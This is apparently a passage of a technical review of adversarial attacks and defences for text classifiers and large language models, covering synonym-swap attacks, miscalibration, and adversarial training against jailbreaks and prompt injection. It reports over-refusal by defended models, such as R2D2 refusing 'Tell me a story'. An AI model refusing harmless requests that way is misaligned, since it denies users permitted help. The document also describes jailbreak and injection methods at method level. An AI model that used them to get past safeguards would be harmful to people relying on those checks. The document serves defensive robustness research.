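In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT classifiers for AG's News and Yelp reviews with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, the last two of which take their replacement words from BERT. They showed crowd workers 100 swaps from each attack in context and asked how much they agreed, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), that the swap preserved the meaning of the passage. Only 24% of TextFooler's swaps had an average rating above 5 ("somewhat agree").

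Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues counted an attack as valid only if all its swaps were valid. If $q$ is the share of valid swaps and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that change $i$ words, the estimated share of valid attacks is

$$\sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

A TextFooler attack that swaps one word has an estimated 24% chance of preserving meaning. The chance falls to 5.8% with two swaps and 1.4% with three. Averaged over all successful attacks, the estimate was about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, with the other two attack methods in between. Hauser and colleagues concluded that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks did not preserve meaning.

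The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are valid or invalid independently of each other. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate too high, because people are probably less willing to accept a sentence with several changes. But valid swaps could be concentrated in certain texts, since some texts contain more words with good synonyms than others. If every text had either only valid swaps or only invalid ones, roughly 24% of TextFooler's attacks would be valid. The 4% estimate is therefore uncertain, but most of the attacks would be invalid even in this extreme case.

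One reason for the poor swaps is that words have several senses. In "I highly recommend it", "commend" is a reasonable replacement for "recommend", but WordNet also offers "urge", which fits a different sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS made on AG's News. Only 20.2% matched the sense in which the original word was used, while 75.4% matched another of its senses. A program identified the senses, and WordNet's distinctions between them are fine, so some mismatches may be harmless.

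The 2021 test took its synonyms from counter-fitted embeddings, which have a similar problem. Chiang and Lee found that, on average, only 1.2 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms in any sense listed by WordNet. The 2021 test's lists were probably better, because it accepted only neighbours within a fixed distance.

### Whether people still give the same label

Swapping a word can change a text's meaning without changing its correct label. A news item about a football match is still about sport if "narrow" becomes "thin". Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 people to label short reviews as positive or negative without showing them the originals. The participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of unaltered reviews and 71.9% of attacked ones.

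The table combines the two studies. They used different texts and models, so the columns are only roughly comparable:

| Attack | Swaps rated above 5 (Hauser and colleagues) | Reviews labelled correctly (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | 3% | 55.4% |
| Improved genetic search | not tested | 87.5% |
| Greedy search | not tested | 86.8% |

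People labelled texts altered by TextFooler, improved genetic search and greedy search almost as accurately as unaltered ones. The 2021 test used improved genetic search and greedy search, as well as PWWS, whose texts people labelled less accurately. Most of the attacked texts in that test therefore probably kept their labels, even if many no longer meant quite the same thing. This evidence is indirect, because Dyrmishi and colleagues studied only sentiment, while the 2021 test involved classifying news by topic. Topics are probably harder to change by accident, since a news item usually contains many clues to its topic.

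### What invalid swaps do to a loss

A consistency term penalises a model for changing its answer, even when the change is correct. Suppose the swaps in the film review do make it more negative, and the model should move from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). At a weight of 6, TRADES still adds $6 \times 0.208 = 1.25$ to the loss. The model can reduce this penalty by ignoring the new words or by becoming less certain about the original review, and both make it a worse classifier.

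Adversarial cross-entropy has a similar fault, since it trains the model to give the altered text its original label. Invalid swaps therefore distort both kinds of loss. They also make test scores harder to interpret, because a model can score well by ignoring real differences in meaning.

These attacks are still useful. A model that resists every permitted swap also resists the valid ones, so a high score is reassuring if the search was thorough. A low score is harder to interpret, because many of the errors may be reasonable responses to the altered texts.

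Real attackers may not care about exact synonyms. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that security research should test methods on security tasks and start from what attackers want. A spammer needs a message to get past the filter and sell the product, so clumsy wording may not matter, but it matters more when the message has to seem genuine. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought a computer had altered 60.3% of the attacked texts, compared with 21.4% of the originals.

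### How confidence scores mislead an attacker

Most attacks on text decide which swap to make by watching the model's probability for the true class. Suppose a classifier with two classes labels a review correctly, and an attacker has a choice of swaps. The table shows the gap between the true and wrong logits, and the probability that the attacker sees. In the last two columns, the model's owner has multiplied every logit by ten:

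| Text | Gap | Probability | Gap, scaled | Probability, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.9933 | 50 | 1 |
| Swap A | 4.8 | 0.9918 | 48 | 1 |
| Swap B | 3 | 0.9526 | 30 | 1 |
| Swaps B and C | −1 | 0.2689 | −10 | 0.00005 |

With the ordinary scores, the attacker can see that swap B does more damage than swap A, and can then add swap C. After scaling, the first three texts all seem to have a probability of exactly 1, because standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability to 1 once the gap exceeds about 17. The attacker then has no reason to prefer swap B and may never find the last text, which the model still misclassifies.

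Gradient-based attacks have the same difficulty, which they also had on image models with very large logits. Extreme underconfidence causes a similar problem by making all the probabilities nearly equal.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe an "illusion of robustness" in badly miscalibrated models, whose confidence doesn't match how often they are right, such as a model that is 99.99% confident but 89% accurate. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on short film reviews and deliberately scaled up its logits, which made it more confident without changing any prediction. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.82% to 54.35%.

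Some training methods cause this by accident. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT, an adversarial training method from image research, and found that its models were almost always nearly 100% confident. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales the gradients during training. Adding it to ordinary training and to PGD also produced overconfident models.

### Removing the illusion

To undo the effect, the tester changes the softmax temperature, which rescales the logits. Raina and colleagues chose the temperature that gave the lowest cross-entropy on a set of labelled validation texts. They ran the attacks on the rescaled model, then tested the original model on the altered texts that these attacks found. The table gives accuracies before and after recalibration, in per cent:

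| Training method | Clean | TextFooler | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no recalibration | 88.96 | 17.82 | 20.42 |
| Ordinary, logits scaled up | 88.96 | 54.35 → 17.82 | 59.29 → 20.45 |
| Ordinary, normalised gradients | 88.56 | 47.22 → 18.79 | 53.03 → 21.36 |
| DDi-AT | 87.90 | 56.54 → 18.36 | 61.07 → 23.08 |
| PGD, normalised gradients | 88.59 | 58.02 → 17.73 | 64.45 → 25.20 |

Recalibration removed nearly all the apparent gains. PGD kept an advantage of about five points under PWWS, which seems real, but none under TextFooler.

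This kind of recalibration did not work on a model that Raina and colleagues had made extremely underconfident. They had to search directly for the temperature at which an attack was most effective. Using that temperature reduced the model's accuracy under TextFooler from 20.98% to 17.82%, the same as the original model's.

They also made models more robust by training with a temperature of 200, which forces the model to push its logits further apart. Even after recalibration, this raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83% and lowered clean accuracy by only one point. The benefit is therefore real, but high-temperature training also changes the model's confidence, so a test without recalibration can exaggerate the benefit. This could explain part of the 41.63% that Wang and Lin reported for a similar method on SST-2.

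### ALP's flat scores

The CNN trained with ALP in the 2021 test correctly classified 178 of 200 unattacked texts (89.0%). Each of five attacks made it misclassify only two of those, which lowered its accuracy to 88.0%. ALP's apparent robustness on images had collapsed under stronger attacks, so the five identical scores might suggest that the attacks were all failing for the same reason.

But Wang and colleagues got similar results with interval bound propagation (IBP). On DBpedia, a set of encyclopaedia entries in 14 classes, a CNN trained with IBP had 97.0% accuracy both without an attack and under all five attacks. Similar scores with and without an attack can therefore mean that few of the word swaps an attack permits change the model's answer. Training on synonyms can cause this by moving their embeddings close together.

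The attacks also didn't stall in every case. On Yahoo! Answers, the ALP-trained CNN had 72.0% accuracy without an attack, 69.0% under the Papernot attack and 62.5% under PWWS and genetic search. The stronger attacks lowered accuracy more, as expected if the model's scores were still guiding them.

Wang and colleagues also tested the ALP-trained CNN on altered texts generated by attacking undefended networks. If misleading scores were protecting the CNN, some of these texts should have fooled it where direct attacks had failed. On AG's News, its accuracy on these texts was 88.0% to 89.0%, no lower than under direct attack. This test is fairly weak, though, because Raina and colleagues found that transferred texts exposed only part of DDi-AT's illusory robustness.

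The form of the loss also gives little reason to expect extreme overconfidence, because multiplying all the logits by ten would multiply ALP's penalty on logit distance by ten. Recalibrating the model would still be worthwhile, since it takes little computation.

Even if the attacks worked properly, the 88.0% could overstate robustness slightly. The published totals don't show whether all five attacks succeeded on the same two texts. If each succeeded on a different pair, an attacker who could try all five would reduce accuracy to 84.0%.

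### Later attacks on the same defence

ATFL, the defence that combines ALP's loss with the FGPM attack, has had one further substantial test, as a baseline in a 2022 paper by Yang and colleagues. That test was not independent, because all three researchers had also worked on the 2021 ATFL paper. No one outside that group appears to have published an attack on ATFL.

They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset, five times as many as in the original test, and added two attacks. One uses particle swarm optimisation, which improves a population of altered texts over several rounds. The other is a label-only attack, which sees the predicted class but no confidence scores. These are ATFL's accuracies, in per cent, with clean accuracy measured on the full test set:

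| Dataset and network | Clean | PWWS | Genetic | Particle swarm | Label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 85.0 | 63.6 | 66.8 | 64.7 | 72.8 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 85.1 | 72.2 | 75.5 | 74.0 | 77.7 |
| Yelp, CNN | 61.4 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 50.2 | 53.9 |
| Yelp, LSTM | 62.4 | 48.0 | 48.8 | 46.9 | 51.9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.5 | 62.5 | 63.1 | 62.5 | 65.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 73.6 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 63.1 |

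The near-perfect protection on AG's News did not carry over to the other datasets. On IMDB, where the texts are much longer, PWWS lowered the ATFL-trained CNN's accuracy by 21.4 points. ATFL still protected the model a great deal, since an undefended CNN kept only 0.6% accuracy under the same attack. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN's result under PWWS was the same as in the original test.

The label-only column is the best available check for misleading scores. A label-only attack ignores the scores, so it should do more damage than the other attacks if ATFL's scores were misleading them. It did less damage in all six rows. Label-only attacks are usually weaker because they have less information, so misleading scores could still make ATFL look slightly more robust than it is, but a large effect is unlikely.

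*TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a stronger label-only attack. It first swaps words at random until the model makes a mistake. It then restores or changes some of the swapped words and checks whether the mistake disappears, to identify which words matter. Against undefended BERT on AG's News, the attack succeeded 63.2% of the time, compared with 45.8% for particle swarm with the same number of queries. Testing ATFL against it would be useful.

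Models trained with ATFL may also have learned to ignore some real differences in meaning. On IMDB, a CNN trained with ATFL was 4.7 points less accurate on clean reviews than an undefended one, but on AG's News the difference was 0.5 points. Sentiment depends more on individual words than topic does, so we would expect this pattern if some of the word swaps used in training had changed the meaning of the text. Attacking the models with antonyms would test this more directly.

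### What a sound test needs

The attacks should be adaptive, meaning that the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021) reports that a spell-checking defence gave almost no protection once attackers could query the whole system, including the spell checker. Hauser and colleagues' own defence has not been tested this way. It averages predictions over randomly altered copies of a text and reduced TextFooler's success rate on AG's News from 85% to 4%, but they generated the attacks without the averaging step. They acknowledge that a real attacker would face the complete system and could adapt to it.

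For losses with a consistency term, an adaptive test could start from several random sets of swaps and maximise the gap between logits directly. The tester should also recalibrate the model and include a label-only attack. A text should count as correct only if every attack fails on it, as in AutoAttack. These tests may require new code, because the standard libraries contain few recent attacks. Wang and Lin noted in 2025 that TextAttack included none developed since 2020.

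People should check a sample of the altered texts. For a classifier, the most relevant check is to have them label each text without seeing the original. Asking them whether each swap preserves meaning is stricter and helps to find bad synonym lists. The limits Li and colleagues placed on attackers make comparisons fairer, but automatic similarity scores can't replace human judgement.

Small details in these limits can greatly change an attack's success rate. TextFooler compares each altered text with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues made it compare with the original, its success rate against undefended BERT on AG's News fell from 85.0% to 25.0%. Requiring more similar words and sentences reduced it to 7.5%. Stricter limits also exclude some valid swaps, so testers should report results at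 several settings.

Wang and Lin recommend using the full test set. For an accuracy of 88%, the standard error is 2.3 points with 200 texts and 0.4 points with all 7,600 test texts from AG's News. At the speeds that Wang and colleagues measured on an undefended LSTM, FGPM would take about 18 minutes to attack all of them, while improved genetic search would take three weeks. A practical compromise is to run fast attacks on every text and slow ones on a large random sample.

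These attacks can only show that a model is less robust than it seemed. A certified bound instead proves that no permitted combination of swaps can change the answer. IBP calculates the lowest and highest value that each logit could take. If the true class's logit is always at least 1.2 and no other logit can exceed 0.9, the prediction is safe. If another logit could reach 1.5, the result is inconclusive, because the two extremes might never occur together. If IBP certified 70% of texts and the strongest attack left 88% correct, the model's true robust accuracy would be between 70% and 88%.

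Useful bounds are hard to obtain for large models. Yang and colleagues left IBP out of their BERT experiments because existing methods could not verify BERT tightly. Training a smaller network to have tight bounds can also make it much less accurate. On Yelp, their LSTM's clean accuracy fell from 64.8% to 42.6%. The guarantee covers only the listed synonyms, so people still need to check the list. For texts as short as SST-2 sentences, a tester can often try every permitted version instead of computing bounds.

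## What carries over to large generative models

The 2021 test used small networks that choose one of four labels. Large generative models write text one token at a time, and their attackers usually want something other than a wrong label. They may use a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to make a model produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write, or a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email.

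No published work seems to have trained a large generative model with TRADES, MART, MMA or CLP, although some paper may have used one as a baseline. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) cites the TRADES paper for the trade-off between robustness and usefulness but trains with a different loss. The evidence is therefore indirect and comes from word swaps on generative models, losses that share some terms with these four, and comparisons of training attacks.

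### Word swaps on a generative model

In *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison closest to the 2021 test. They attacked Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using typing errors and synonym swaps, including TextFooler and PWWS. One of their baselines was FreeLB, which trains on small perturbations of the word embeddings. Their own defence uses a small network to choose which of three models handles each input, and two of those models can refuse to answer.

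They calculate the hybrid's accuracy only on the inputs it answers. The last column multiplies that accuracy by the share of inputs answered, to estimate how many of all the attacked inputs get a correct answer. All figures are in per cent:

| Dataset | Undefended: clean, attacked | FreeLB: clean, attacked | Hybrid, attacked: accuracy, refused | Hybrid, attacked: correct share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
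| FEVER (fact-checking) | 51.8, 24.5 | 76.3, 67.3 | 89.4, 81.1 | 16.9 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 44.0, 51.0 | 46.8, 43.8 | 79.9, 90.0 | 8.0 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 68.1, 48.0 | 74.1, 22.1 | 87.2, 86.5 | 11.8 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 52.6, 40.6 | 82.1, 65.0 | 94.1, 96.8 | 3.0 |

FreeLB helped a great deal on FEVER and SIQA, but on CSQA the model trained with it was less than half as accurate under attack as the undefended model. Abouzaid and colleagues blame the mismatch between continuous perturbations in training and discrete swaps in the test. That mismatch was present on all four datasets, so it can't be the whole explanation. Some measurements are also odd. The undefended model did better on HotpotQA under attack than without one, which shouldn't happen if the attack works.

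The hybrid's high accuracies depend on refusing most attacked inputs. Refusing is sensible where a wrong answer is worse than none, but it differs from answering correctly despite the attack, which the 2021 test measured.

### Why consistency is not enough

An attacker who swaps synonyms in a news item doesn't change its topic, so a classifier should give it the same label before and after the swap. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this aim, "label invariance", with "output safety", the aim in defending against jailbreaks. A safe model avoids harmful text whatever the prompt. A model that gives the same harmful answer to a plain request and a disguised one is unsafe even though its answers are consistent.

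Suppose a model can refuse a harmful request, give the harmful answer or write something else. The first model in this table refuses most harmful requests made without an attack but often complies under attack. The second usually complies with or without an attack.

| | Plain request | Attacked request | KL divergence | TRADES loss, weight 6 | Adversarial cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
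| First model | (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.208 | 1.61 | 0.92 |
| Second model | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) | 0 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

The cross-entropy losses use refusal as the correct label. TRADES can also train for refusal in principle, since its clean term teaches the model to refuse plain requests and its KL term extends the refusal to attacked ones. But at its usual weight, the TRADES loss does not distinguish between these two models, while adversarial cross-entropy is clearly lower for the first.

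Real answers are longer than one choice, so a consistency term has to compare predictions at every token. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines generative robustness this way, using the divergence between a model's step-by-step predictions before and after a small change to the prompt. The second model would get a perfect score on this measure.

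### A current objective, term by term

Hu and colleagues train with an objective that is typical of recent work. With $x$ for a harmful prompt, $y^-$ for a harmful answer, $y^+$ for a refusal and $u$ for an ordinary prompt, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\delta}\Big[-\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x+\delta) + \log p_\theta(y^- \mid x+\delta)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid u)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid u)\big)$$

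averaged over the training prompts. Here $\delta$ is a perturbation of the prompt's embeddings, and $\theta_0$ stands for the model's weights before adversarial training.

- The first term, the "toward" loss, is adversarial cross-entropy with the refusal as the true label.
- The second, the "away" loss, lowers the probability of the harmful answer.
- The third keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts close to what it was. Without it, the model could do well by refusing everything.

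The toward and away losses add up to $0.916 - 0.693 = 0.22$ for the first model in the example and $1.609 - 0.357 = 1.25$ for the second.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) presents the field's methods in the same way, as an adversarial loss plus a utility loss. Both this objective and TRADES can contain a KL divergence, but it does a different job in each:

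| | TRADES | Current objective |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on attacked inputs | KL divergence from the clean prediction | Cross-entropy towards a refusal, and a push away from the harmful answer |
| Loss on clean or ordinary inputs | Cross-entropy with the true label | KL divergence from the original model's prediction |
| What the KL term compares | One model on two inputs | Two models on one input |
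| Effect of a larger KL weight | More robustness, less clean accuracy | Less change on ordinary prompts, usually less robustness |

The current objective is thus closer to the "standard" training of the 2021 test than to TRADES. It always includes the adversarial cross-entropy that the failed version of TRADES lacked. Nobody seems to have replaced the toward and away losses in such an objective with a consistency term, so its success doesn't show that a TRADES-type loss would fail here.

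The away loss is similar to a term in MART's boosted cross-entropy, $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the most likely wrong class. The developers of R2D2, an earlier defence, had suggested using this form for the away loss, with $p$ as the probability of the harmful answer. Xhonneux and colleagues tried it and got a considerably worse trade-off between robustness and usefulness than with $\log p$. As $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.01, $-\log(1-p)$ falls from 0.69 to 0.01 and can barely fall further, while $\log p$ falls from $-0.69$ to $-4.61$ and can keep falling. Xhonneux and colleagues added cut-offs to stop $\log p$ from dominating, but Hu and colleagues later removed them and found that robustness improved. The comparison of the two forms is the closest thing to a test of a MART component on a generative model, though it leaves out MART's weighted consistency term.

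MART's other idea, giving some examples more weight, also appears in recent work on language models. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) considers all reweightings of the training set within a fixed divergence of the original and minimises the highest average loss among them, which emphasises the harder adversarial examples. MART instead sets its weights by the model's confidence on the clean input.

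### Perturbing embeddings and hidden layers

R2D2 (2024) trained a model against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of real tokens that an automatic search appends to a harmful request. One example took more than 2,500 forward passes through the model. Xhonneux and colleagues replaced this search with ten gradient steps inside a norm ball around each token's embedding, with a radius of 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), kept R2D2's toward, away and utility losses. One weight update took 3.2 seconds, compared with 1,568 seconds for R2D2, and training as a whole needed at least 299 times fewer passes.

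Training against continuous attacks, which use points in embedding space that correspond to no text, generally protected five small models against attacks made of real tokens. However, an attack called PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still often succeeded on two of them. A control run with the same kind of fine-tuning but no perturbations gained no robustness. Across models, the loss under continuous attack had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under suffix attack, but the reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that only four models were compared.

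Xhonneux and colleagues also found that R2D2 had learned to refuse harmless requests phrased like the harmful commands in its training data. For example, it refused "Tell me a story", which has the same grammar as those commands. Common benchmarks did not reveal this because they tested the model without the chat format that users see.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturbed the model's hidden layers as well as its embeddings. Their training attack changes the activations at four layers to make a particular harmful answer more likely. On Llama 3 8B they kept ordinary behaviour stable with a KL term like the one above, which generally worked better for them than further training on ordinary conversations. These are the percentages of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three seeds:

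| Attack | Undefended | Refusal training, no perturbations | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Supplying the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Suffix search (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples plus a suffix | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

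Refusal training alone, using the toward and away losses on unperturbed prompts, produced most of the improvement against five of the six attacks. Adding perturbations produced the rest and was essential against PAIR, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.8% to 61.3%.

### Combining rephrased requests with continuous perturbations

Later tests were much harsher. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) counted a harmful request as unsafe if any one of seven attacks succeeded on it, and CAT failed on more than two thirds of requests by that standard.

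Their own method, MixAT, moves the centre of the norm ball. For half of the training batches it first rephrases the harmful request, using one of 40 persuasion strategies, and then perturbs the embeddings of the rephrased text. The other half perturbs the plain request. For comparison, a variant called DualAT trains on rephrasings and on perturbations but never applies both to one prompt. The results are for Zephyr-7B, in per cent. The last column gives the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered, so higher is better there:

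| Training method | Suffix search | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT | 12.5 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| Rephrasings only | 55.0 | 15.0 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| DualAT | 10.0 | 15.0 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 12.5 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with some suffixes | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

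Continuous training can protect against attacks that use real tokens, since CAT cut the success of suffix attacks from 85.0% to 12.5%. It did much less against PAIR, which may replace most of the wording and so move the prompt far outside the ball around the original request. Training on rephrasings alone had the opposite pattern. Most of the gain came from covering both kinds of attack, which DualAT already did. MixAT's lead over DualAT is only three requests out of 40.

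The published figures for PAIR conflict. Xhonneux and colleagues reported that it succeeded 40% of the time against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. Dékány and colleagues tested the released versions and measured 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT, which reverses the order. The CAT row in the table is for a model that Dékány and colleagues retrained, not the released version. Both groups used 40 requests from the same collection, so differences in how they ran the attack probably matter more than the choice of requests.

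At least one attack succeeded on 82.5% of requests when Llama 3 8B was trained with CAT, and on 25.0% when it was trained with MixAT. But the MixAT model answered only 40.0% of the harmless requests, down from 98.0% before training, so some of its safety came from refusing too much.

Generating attacks against the current model during training helped here too, as Ivgi and Berant had found with synonym swaps on BERT. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the adversarial prompts in advance against the original Llama 3 model, the share of unsafe requests rose from 25.0% to 52.5%. Searching for real suffixes during training was still slow, and using them for a tenth of the examples lengthened a run on Zephyr from about two hours to sixteen.

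### Requests in unfamiliar words

Hu and colleagues argue that adversarial training for language models searches thoroughly for the worst perturbation of each training prompt but covers too few prompts. A model may resist an elaborate attack and then comply with the same request in the past tense.

Their method, DAT, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text in any position. Given a harmful answer, it generates varied prompts that might lead to that answer. DAT keeps the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts for each request and perturbs their embeddings as CAT does. It sets no limit on the radius and restricts only the number of steps, as FreeLB++ had done for BERT. These are the percentages of 100 harmful requests on which attacks against Llama 3 8B succeeded:

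| Training method | Suffix search | Generated prompts | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39 | 98 | 100 |
| CAT | 4 | 88 | 88 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 94 | 94 |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4 | 77 | 77 |
| Generated prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 23 | 88 |
| DAT | 8 | 32 | 36 |

Generated prompts broke every older defence, although they are readable text and no one had optimised them against the model under attack. Training on such prompts without perturbations left the model vulnerable to other attacks, so DAT needed both the prompts and the perturbations. Hu and colleagues also found that training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 best reduced the share of generated prompts the model resisted from 78% to 39%.

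The comparison favours DAT, because its training prompts came from the same generator as the strongest attack in the test. The other four attacks each succeeded on at most 13% of requests with CAT, 8% with DAT and 4% with MixAT. The table is therefore better evidence that each method leaves models vulnerable to kinds of prompts missing from its training than that DAT has fixed this problem. The 2021 test could not have revealed this vulnerability, because its training and test swaps came from the same synonym sets.

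### Text-scoring models and inserted content

Judging whether a generated answer is harmful requires another model or a person. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) avoids this difficulty by studying models that give a text a single score. These are retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query, rerankers, which put those passages in order, and reward models, which rate a language model's responses during its training. An attack succeeds if it makes the model score a text higher than the text deserves.

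Some of their attacks edit existing words, and others insert new text. The table shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised the score of a relevant passage or a preferred response, in per cent:

| Training method | Retriever | Reranker | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.2 | 21.1 | 2.33 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 30.2 | 21.8 | 2.04 |
| PGD on embeddings | 28.2 | 20.1 | 1.99 |
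| Similar scores for paraphrases | 29.6 | 21.1 | 2.23 |
| Inserted text | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Combined, without paraphrases | 10.4 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Neither PGD training nor token-swap training helped reliably against inserted text. Token-swap training did help against token-swap attacks, raising the average number of edits needed to fool the reranker from 62 to 178. Robustness to one attack did not reliably transfer to another, whether the training used real tokens or continuous points.

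The paraphrase method is the closest of these to the image losses. It adds the squared difference between the scores of a text and its paraphrase to the usual ranking loss. Because each text has only one score, this is logit pairing with a paraphrase in place of an attacked text. The method gave little robustness, and the reranker became slightly easier to fool with token swaps, which took 55 edits instead of 62. But another language model had written the paraphrases without trying to mislead the scorer, so the result is weak evidence about how a consistency term would work on worst-case texts.

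For edits and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues replaced the squared difference with a one-sided penalty, $\max(0,\, s(x') - s(x))^2$, where $s$ is the score, $x$ is the original text and $x'$ is the altered text. If the original scores 2.0 and the altered text scores 2.5, both penalties are 0.25. If the altered text scores 1.5, the squared difference is still 0.25 but the one-sided penalty is zero. The one-sided penalty suits the task better because irrelevant text should never raise a score but may reasonably lower it.

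The combined method also improved generative models indirectly. Tamber and colleagues trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one against an ordinary reward model and one against a robust reward model. In one comparison, a judging model preferred responses from the version trained against the robust reward model 46.1% of the time and responses from the other version 39.9% of the time. The rest were ties.

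### Prompt injection, where the outputs should match

With prompt injection, consistency is the goal again. A user who asks for a summary of an email should get the same summary whether or not the email contains a hidden instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, start from an ideal model that satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{inj}}) = \pi_{0}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

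where $\pi_0$ is the original, undefended model, $x_{\text{clean}}$ is the input without the injection and $x_{\text{inj}}$ is the input with it. The ideal model doesn't exist, but during training the defender has both the original model and the clean input, and so can compute what the ideal model would predict.

Their loss modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model $\pi_\theta$ to prefer a good response $y_w$ to a bad one $y_l$. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, the SecPO loss is

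$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{inj}}) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

$r(y)$ is positive when the response $y$ is more likely under the new model with the injected input than under the original model without the injection. Ordinary DPO uses $x_{\text{inj}}$ for both models in $r(y)$, so it keeps the new model close to the original's behaviour on injected inputs, where the original tends to follow the attacker's instructions. Xhonneux and colleagues had already used unattacked prompts for the reference model in a related loss, CAPO, because training was unstable otherwise.

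The change gives more weight to the examples on which the injection worked best. If an injection shifts the original model's preference towards the bad response by $\Delta$, measured in log-probability, the SecPO gradient is the DPO gradient multiplied by

$$\frac{1+e^{m}}{1+e^{m-\beta\Delta}}$$

where $m$ is the quantity inside DPO's logistic function. At the start of training $m$ is zero, so an example with $\beta\Delta = 2$ gets 1.76 times its DPO weight. By the time $m$ reaches 3, the factor is 5.7. An injection that had no effect on the original model keeps its DPO weight throughout.

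Like TRADES, SecPO compares predictions on an attacked input and a clean one. But SecPO's clean prediction comes from a frozen model, so training can't move it towards the attacked prediction, as it can in TRADES. SecPO's loss also uses a specified good response and bad response, which a pure consistency term doesn't.

Chen and colleagues combined this loss with a training attack that uses real text. Another language model proposes and refines injections, and training uses the strongest of up to 240 candidates. Across three adaptive attacks, this adversarial training cut the success rate by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence trained with DPO on fixed injections. Replacing DPO with SecPO cut it by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, an attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their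 27-billion-parameter model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign.

They also released the injections their search found. Training on this fixed set requires no further search, and in their experiments it lowered attack success rates by a factor of 2.5 to 22.5. For this threat, training on real text worked well, and adding a comparison with the clean prediction improved the loss considerably. But DPO and SecPO both train directly on the desired response to the attacked input, so the result doesn't show that a consistency term would be enough without that direct training.
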